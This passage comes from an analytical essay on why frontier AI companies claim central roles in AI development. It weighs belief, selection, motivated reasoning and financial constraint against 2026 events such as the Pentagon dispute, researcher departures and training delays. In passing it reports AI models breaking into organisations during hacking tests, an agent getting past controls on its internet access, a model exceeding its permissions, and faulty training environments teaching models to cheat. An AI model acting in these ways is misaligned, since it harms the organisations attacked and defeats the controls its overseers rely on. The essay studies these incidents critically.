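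Unlike people assigned a side at random, people at frontier developers chose theirs, usually because they already agreed with it. A survey showing that Anthropic's employees trust Anthropic more than outsiders do would therefore not prove that working there had changed their minds. Spamann notes the same problem with studies of practising lawyers, who are too optimistic about their own cases but also choose which side to work for.

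The size of the effect does not carry over to companies either. The students were inexperienced, had little at stake and may have behaved as they thought the experimenters wanted, and Autor gives all three as reasons to doubt that the results apply elsewhere. The students also made their guesses alone, whereas a company has internal critics who can point out mistakes, though those critics may share the company's premises, since selection brought many of them there. The researchers could compare each guess with a judge's award. Nobody has a comparable measure of a careful company's effect on the risk from AI, so neither the company nor its critics can easily find out that they were wrong.

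### What "Core views" leaves out

In notes last updated in April 2023, Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher and software designer, complained that Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* had "no discussion anywhere here of anyone's incentives". He meant the incentives of the founders, funders, employees, former employees and the organisation itself. He expected all of them to face enormous incentives to speed up, so he thought a claim that they would resist needed "extended justification".

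He was almost entirely right. Anthropic did warn that competition could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy AI. It also wrote that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, and that this concern shaped its governance and hiring. But it presented this as a difficult balance and never discussed how its own people's interests might affect the balance they chose. It also said very little about why it expected to avoid these dangers.

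In the document's one admission of possible bias, Anthropic conceded that its work might have biased its forecast of very rapid progress, but it made no such concession about its own role. It argued that the forecast was still too plausible to dismiss confidently. This is a good answer, because people should prepare for rapid progress even if it is only fairly likely. It would not work so well for the claim that Anthropic should be among the builders of advanced AI, which depends on whether the company reduces risk by slightly more than it adds. A moderate bias could reverse that result. The 1997 experiment also suggests that a general admission of bias does little good unless people list specific weaknesses.

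### The argument from constraint

Some critics think this attention to leaders' beliefs is misplaced. They argue that only companies that seek profit can remain at the frontier, because the investors and technology companies that pay for the best models expect a return. If a developer seemed likely to spend billions on a model and then withhold it for reasons well beyond legal liability, its backers would do better to fund a less scrupulous competitor. A developer that wants to keep its backers must therefore behave like any other profit-seeking company, whatever its founders intended. On this view, unusual corporate structures and voluntary safety policies survive only as long as they cost little, and a company's policy proposals deserve the same scepticism as any other lobbying.

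The argument doesn't depend on companies acting in bad faith, and it explains why companies with very different founders behave so similarly. It explains what they write less well, since an ordinary profitable company doesn't usually claim that humanity needs it to survive. Constraint explains the builder's role best, because people who pay for frontier models want the company to keep building them. Investors have no obvious reason to insist that the company also judge its own safety, except that an outside judge might delay sales.

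It also exaggerates how tight the constraint is. Safer models are often better products, so many precautions pay for themselves. Investors who want a share of a leading company may also accept some expensive precautions, particularly if they cannot vote, like most of Anthropic's large outside owners. And the constraint applies only to a company that insists on staying at the frontier. Its leaders could do safety research on other companies' models instead, which would take far less money. If they choose not to because they believe a careful company must be at the frontier, then they face the constraint because of that belief, and they still have to defend the belief.

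### A self-image that adjusts

A harsher criticism combines constraint with motivated reasoning. Its supporters accept that many people at frontier developers are sincere and that the companies do real safety work. But they claim that when growth and safety seriously conflict, a company always chooses growth, and the people inside then revise their idea of what being responsible means to fit the decision. Those who cannot accept the new idea resign or lose their jobs. Those who remain can honestly say that the company has lived up to its values, because they now understand those values differently.

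This account doesn't assume that anyone is a hypocrite, which makes it more believable than a conspiracy. Its weakness is that it can explain almost anything a company does. Critics can call a cheap safety measure a harmless habit and an expensive one publicity. The claim is worth testing only if its supporters say beforehand what would change their minds. A fair test would be whether a company gave up a very large contract to keep a safety rule, and then kept the rule for years. Some employees reply that they feel no need to make excuses for their employer, and that they disagree with many of its decisions but stay because they can do useful work there.

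### What counts as evidence

Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, can show which observations would help tell the explanations apart. The odds of one explanation against another after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. In a simplified case, either belief drives the company, and it would give up its role if the premises failed, or interest drives it, and it would keep the role anyway. The example that follows starts with someone who thinks these equally likely, and all its figures are invented.

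A sincere company would probably publish a plan with itself at the centre, and a self-interested one would be only slightly more likely to. If the chances are 90% and 95%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, and a reader who thought the company 50% likely to be sincere should lower that only to about 49% after reading such a plan. The plan is almost useless as evidence of motive. Critics who treat it as proof of self-interest are mistaken, as are supporters who treat its earnest tone as proof of sincerity.

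An act against the company's interest is far more informative. If a sincere company would take such a step 50% of the time and a self-interested one 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 5, and seeing the step raises the probability that the company is sincere from 50% to 83%. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach 56%.

| What the company does | Probability if belief drives it | Probability if interest drives it | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
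|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a plan with itself at the centre | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| Takes a costly step against its interest | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| Passes up the chance to take that step | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 36% |
| Takes a step that also brings good publicity | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 56% |

Passing up one chance is weaker evidence than taking it, because even a sincere company would pass it up half the time. But if a company passes up three such chances, and each decision is independent, the probability of belief falls to about 15%. The last row shows that a step hardly changes the odds if it was also good for the company's reputation, which is why the two sides argue so much about whether a sacrifice was real.

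Constraints make it harder to infer a company's beliefs from its actions. Suppose investors leave so little room that even a sincere company would take the costly step only 20% of the time. Taking the step then raises the probability of belief to 67% instead of 83%. Not taking it lowers the probability only to 47%, since a sincere company would usually have done the same. Outsiders can therefore learn most from decisions people made while they had a real choice, such as those of a founder before the company signed large contracts or of an employee who could afford to leave.

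## Testing the explanations against what people and companies did

Nobody can randomly assign researchers to Anthropic or to its critics, as Babcock and her colleagues assigned students to the role of a motorcyclist or a driver. The nearest substitute is to compare people or companies that are alike in one respect and different in another. Insiders and outsiders sometimes hold similar views about the danger of AI, several people have changed employers, and Google DeepMind has a different source of money than its two rivals. Companies also sometimes have to choose between their principles and their interests.

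### Similar views of the danger, different employers

If belief explains the companies' plans, people who agree about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it is should recommend similar things, unless they disagree about another premise, such as what rivals would do. If motivated reasoning explains the plans, insiders should take whichever view lets their company keep building, mainly on premises that nobody can check. Selection would produce the same pattern, because people who doubted those premises would not have joined the companies. If constraint is the main cause, insiders may agree with outsiders about nearly everything while their companies keep building.

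In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers who agreed about the danger of AI made different choices about whether to keep working in the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and left the industry, writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% and added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

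Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days later. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that he repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point. Amodei wrote that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models, and warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet. According to Infobae, the two men differed only on the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, while the one step Amodei took alone was to let outsiders watch. Anthropic has since delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals, so the difference is smaller than it was in September.

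Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind Plan A, told Lawfare that he expects superintelligence before 2030. He ranks loss of control over AI as the greatest danger, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and bioterrorism. Amodei shares many of these worries. But Kokotajlo calls fully automated AI research a power grab even if the AI stays perfectly obedient, because the chief executive in command of it might be able to control the US government. A leader who trusts his own company has less reason to rank concentration of power so high.

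The main disagreement is over what happens if a careful company stops. Coxon described it in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish. He thinks many people at OpenAI have not fully taken in the risks. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the risks well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves. Coxon's account of Anthropic matches the belief explanation, but he rejects the belief and considers the gamble arrogant because it requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

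People who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because of a small difference in how much they think a company's presence speeds up the race. In the earlier break-even example, a careful company lowered the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points before any effect of acceleration. Someone who thinks the acceleration adds 2 points should stay, and someone who thinks it adds 4 should leave. Nobody can measure acceleration that precisely, so a person could settle the question by self-interest or temperament without noticing.

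Insiders and outsiders also differ less over an ideal agreement than over what to do without one. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in June that it would support a pause if several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same conditions. Kokotajlo's plan also depends on an international agreement. Some people doubted Anthropic's offer. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". By November Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. His answer would help show whether he builds advanced AI because of his rivals or would want to build it anyway.

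This comparison is weak evidence for any one explanation. People's recommendations tend to match their employers' interests, but people who stop accepting the case for building often leave, so outsiders cannot easily distinguish selection from motivated reasoning. Employment also does not fully determine people's positions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, and hundreds more had signed the employees' letter on pacing.

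### People who changed sides or employers

Changing jobs changes a person's position but not their character or most of their knowledge. If belief drives their recommendations, these should stay the same through the move or change because of new evidence. If selection is at work, a change of mind should come before the move and cause it. If motivated reasoning is at work, their views should drift towards whatever the new job rewards, whether they join a critic or a developer. If constraint is at work, their opinions should stay the same, but they should say more after they leave.

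Miles Brundage's support for outside scrutiny of AI developers hardly changed after he left OpenAI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which he co-wrote with Askell and Hadfield while at the company, proposed opening more of AI development to outsiders, among other measures. He later led OpenAI's policy research and its preparations for AGI. He now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 to develop independent audits of frontier developers. He did become more open in his criticism of OpenAI, for instance over its account of the GPT-2 release.

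Brundage's new job gives him a stake in audits. MINT Research, a newsletter on AI governance, reports that AVERI supported an Illinois law that, starting in 2028, will require independent audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But he argued for outside scrutiny years before he could benefit from it. AVERI also refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, although it accepts free use of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. Brundage has suggested that audited companies could pay for audits but not choose the auditor. His case is good evidence that a person can hold the same view in two very different jobs.

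Kokotajlo published both of his group's long scenarios after leaving OpenAI, so they are better evidence of what he came to believe than of how leaving changed his views. He has responded to evidence in the companies' favour, though, which suggests that he doesn't just want to think badly of his former employer. He told Lawfare that until recently the companies' plan had basically been to race ahead, and that he was very encouraged when more than a thousand employees signed the letter and their employers reacted favourably.

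Coxon's resignation cost him money. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before their shares vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Two more months would have given him shares in a company that was about to list at a value of roughly $1.5 trillion. Giving them up is strong evidence that he means what he says, though not that he is right about Anthropic. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make people cut corners. He left because of a prediction that colleagues with the same information could reasonably dispute.

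Amodei has changed employers too. At OpenAI in 2019, he wanted the company to scale up its models quickly and hold them back from release. At Anthropic, he still thinks a careful developer should be at the frontier, and has changed his mind only about which company that should be. Someone who sincerely held this view would leave an employer once he decided it was no longer careful enough. But someone inclined to see himself as the careful one would also always think that the company he works for deserves the role, so Amodei's move alone is not enough to tell which description fits him.

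Amodei's change of mind about pace is better evidence, because his job stayed the same. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* attributes his new view to AI's growing part in building its successors since the middle of 2026 and to the break-in at Hugging Face. He moved towards the critics even though a slowdown could cost Anthropic money. This supports belief as an explanation only for his view on how fast the industry should go. He has not changed his mind about whether Anthropic should help build advanced AI.

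Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic shows how selection works. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" there. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue his research on supervising AI systems more capable than people. His aims stayed the same, but he changed his mind about which employer would support them.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in early 2025. In 2023 he wrote that the world would ideally pause AI development, but he was unsure whether a partial pause would help. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy follows similar reasoning. Karnofsky expressed this doubt before he joined, so the job did not cause it, but working there may have given him a reason to keep doubting, especially as he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

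The people who leave and explain why are not a random sample. Suppose 60 researchers leave a company, 50 for better offers and 10 because they are alarmed. If only the alarmed ones write about it, the public will conclude that departing researchers are alarmed, though most were not. Researchers who became less worried while working there usually stay, so they have no departure to explain. The well-known cases therefore show what kinds of change are possible, but not how common each kind is. They support belief and selection more than motivated reasoning, because none of these people clearly adopted a new employer's view after joining.

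### What Google's money changes

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and on selling their models, while Alphabet funds Google DeepMind mostly from advertising income. If the need for money shapes how companies describe themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic should claim the larger roles, because investors and recruits need a reason to choose them over a richer company. If leaders' beliefs are the main cause, each company's claims should match those beliefs, however the company is funded. If motivated reasoning is the main cause, the staff whose wealth depends most on AI should be the least willing to slow down.

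Google DeepMind does claim the smallest role. Shah and colleagues' paper describes what any developer should do, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have written that they need to be at the frontier. Safe Superintelligence also fits the pattern, since it raised money from investors for a plan it would carry out entirely by itself. A company that didn't need investors' money might have written less about its own importance.

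Google's conduct is much less distinctive. While Anthropic was delaying a training run, Google was releasing its Gemini 4 models. Google faces competition despite its advertising business, because a better AI system elsewhere could draw people away from its products. It also needs outside capital for AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. The source of a company's money may therefore affect what it says about its role much more than it affects how fast it builds AI.

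Google was also slower to disclose its failures. Its Gemini models broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google reported this on 18 September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins at three organisations on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs. But OpenAI had announced its own break-in nine days earlier, which may have prompted Anthropic's review. Meta, which also depends on advertising, disclosed an incident on 5 August, so the source of a company's money does not explain the timing well.

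Google has given outsiders limited access to its models. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside protected hardware that hid the evaluators' questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. MINT Research describes this as a working design for audits that protect both sides' secrets, though some of Google's code remained closed to inspection. The model was small and from an earlier generation, and nobody published its safety score. Anthropic gave METR much more access, similar to an employee's. Google claims a smaller role for itself than Anthropic does, and in this case it also accepted less outside scrutiny.

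Employees' shareholdings provide another test. Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in Alphabet, which earns most of its income from other businesses, while Anthropic's staff hold shares in a company that works only on AI. This should make Anthropic's employees more reluctant to slow down, but they supplied almost half the signatures on the employees' letter, although Google is far larger. This is probably because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. The letter also asked for a slowdown across the industry, which might not reduce the value of Anthropic's shares much.

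A comparison of only three companies cannot support a firm conclusion. Google DeepMind is older, belongs to a much larger company with a more cautious legal department, and has leaders with different ideas. Any of these differences could explain why its researchers wrote a technical paper while the other companies wrote manifestos. But Google DeepMind needs outside money least and is racing too, which counts against the idea that dependence on investors keeps companies racing.

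### Acts against interest

If a company's leaders believe their own arguments, the company should sometimes give up money or a lead when nobody is forcing it to. If interest is the main cause, steps that look like sacrifices should turn out to be minor, profitable or unavoidable. Under constraint, a company should make only sacrifices that do not threaten its place at the frontier. Motivated reasoning may lead a company's leaders to sincerely count a small sacrifice as a large one.

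A company's sacrifice should be judged by what its leaders expected to lose when they decided, because a risky choice can turn out well by luck. Publicity also matters. When Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, few people were watching, so it had little reputation to gain. Its decisions in 2026 had a worldwide audience, which makes them weaker evidence of conviction even if the company gave up as much.

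#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Amodei refused to give way because he feared that the military might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon then began removing Claude from its systems. It may also forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department, though other parts of the government can still buy them.

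Two courts applied different rules and reached different results. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary.

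The direct cost was probably modest. A hypothetical loss of $1 billion a year in work would have been about 3% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. The larger danger was that the label would scare off other customers, and Amodei could not know in February whether it would. It evidently did not scare off many. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported in June that Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up. But Nolan lists the Pentagon among the risks that Anthropic described to investors.

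No law required Anthropic to refuse, and the government was pressing it not to. The only obvious benefit was a better reputation, particularly among recruits and customers who dislike military uses of AI. With the invented figures used earlier, a costly step like this raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 83%. If a self-interested company would refuse 20% of the time instead of 10% because it hoped to improve its reputation, the probability rises only to 71%, which is still a considerable increase. The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence in 2026 that Anthropic's leaders will risk money for a principle.

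Anthropic's refusal of the military is much weaker evidence about the role the company gives itself. Anthropic was insisting on its own judgement about how people may use its model, which is a central part of that role. It could have done this out of conviction or simply to keep control of its product. Amodei's support for a regulator that could stop Anthropic's training is more direct evidence, but he has not yet had to obey one.

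#### Anthropic's restricted model and its delays

Anthropic kept Mythos, its model with exceptional skill at finding software weaknesses, from general release between February and June. Meanwhile, it worked with partners who used the preview version to find and repair those weaknesses. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic earned about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year. If a wider release had added 10% (again an invented figure), the four-month wait cost about $1.1 billion.

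Other considerations made the restriction less of a sacrifice. An early release could have helped criminals break into thousands of systems, and Anthropic told investors that people might sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company could also keep using Mythos in its own research. It still gave up sales during a close race, so the decision is moderately good evidence that it acted from conviction.

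The pauses over training are weaker evidence. In August Anthropic said it had stopped using some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, for several weeks. The pause came after its models had broken into other organisations during tests. According to Infobae, Amodei attributed Anthropic's incidents, which were similar to OpenAI's but less serious, partly to faulty environments that the company had failed to filter out. Repairing these environments makes models safer, but it also makes the models better products, since a faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic would therefore have had a commercial reason to pause even if it did not care about preventing a catastrophe.

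The later delay to pretraining was a bigger sacrifice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. But smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says these will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic had also released new versions of two models on 9 November. It could easily afford the wait. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand even before it sold shares to the public.

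Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, well above the gains reported earlier that day, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking the indexes of MSCI, a financial data company, had to buy the stock that afternoon. The essay also contained commercial news about how Claude was speeding up work on in-house replacements for outside software. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei described this. Nobody can tell how much of the rise in Anthropic's shares reflected approval of the delay, but investors plainly did not treat it as a serious loss.

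Anthropic also had reputational reasons to act. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. These events may have encouraged the company to publicise the delay, but they did not cause it, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in an October filing. According to Tech Trenches, the company presented the delay there as a risk to its business.

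#### OpenAI's restrictions and pauses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. This limit probably cost OpenAI little money, because most customers do not need those abilities, and a large cyberattack carried out with Astra could have ruined the company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. OpenAI had the same reason to avoid such an incident.

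OpenAI also paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and stopped more of its training in September after an agent got past the controls on its internet access. The August restrictions were a smaller sacrifice than they might seem, because other models used most of the computing power that OpenAI withdrew from Astra. OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face breach, and US officials were investigating the industry, so a company that cared about safety only for the sake of its own survival might have paused too.

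Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and OpenAI was seeking tens of billions of dollars from investors. But the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it, and business customers would not want an agent like that either. If the model had been reliable but dangerous in a way customers would never notice, withholding it would have been much better evidence of conviction.

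| What the company did in 2026 | Likely cost | What made it cheaper or forced it | Evidence of conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Defence work, and possibly other customers | A better reputation with some recruits and customers | Fairly strong |
| Anthropic held back Mythos for four months | Perhaps $1 billion in sales, and part of its lead | Legal risk, and continued use inside the company | Moderate |
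| Anthropic paused risky training environments | Some weeks of training on certain tasks | Recent break-ins, and the need to repair faulty tasks | Weak |
| Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run | At least six weeks, and more than 100 staff moved | Plenty of cash, continued smaller research, and good publicity | Weak to moderate |
| OpenAI limited Astra's hacking abilities | Small | The danger of lawsuits and regulation | Weak |
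| OpenAI paused training | Some delay, though most of the computing power went to other models | The Hugging Face breach and official investigations | Weak |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A new flagship model during a close race | Customers would not want an agent that exceeds its permissions | Moderate |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of all these acts together would be wrong, because one motive, such as a wish to avoid regulation, could explain several of them. The acts show that both companies will sometimes make sacrifices for safety or principle, but that is a narrower point than the question about roles. Neither company gave up its place at the frontier or handed a decision to someone who could overrule it, so the acts don't show what either would do if it came to doubt the case for building advanced AI.

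| Explanation | Insiders and outsiders | People who moved | Google's different funding | Acts against interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Fits. People who agree about the danger disagree about what rivals would do | Fits well. Brundage kept his view, and Amodei changed his on pace after new evidence | Fits partly. The companies describe their roles differently but build in much the same way | Fits the Pentagon dispute, and to a lesser degree Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra |
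| Selection | Fits. People who reject the case for building often leave | Fits well. Leike and Karnofsky held their main views before joining Anthropic | Fits. Anthropic's staff signed the letter in large numbers despite owning shares | Little bearing |
| Motivated reasoning | Fits. The disagreement concerns something nobody can measure | Little support. None of the joiners clearly changed sides, though Amodei has always worked at the company he considers careful | Little support. Owning shares in an AI company did not make staff oppose pacing | Possible. Leaders may overrate cheap sacrifices |
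| Constraint | Fits. Insiders admit the danger, and their companies carry on | Fits partly. Brundage criticised OpenAI more openly after leaving | Fits what the companies claim, but Google also races without depending on investors | Fits. No sacrifice took either company off the frontier |
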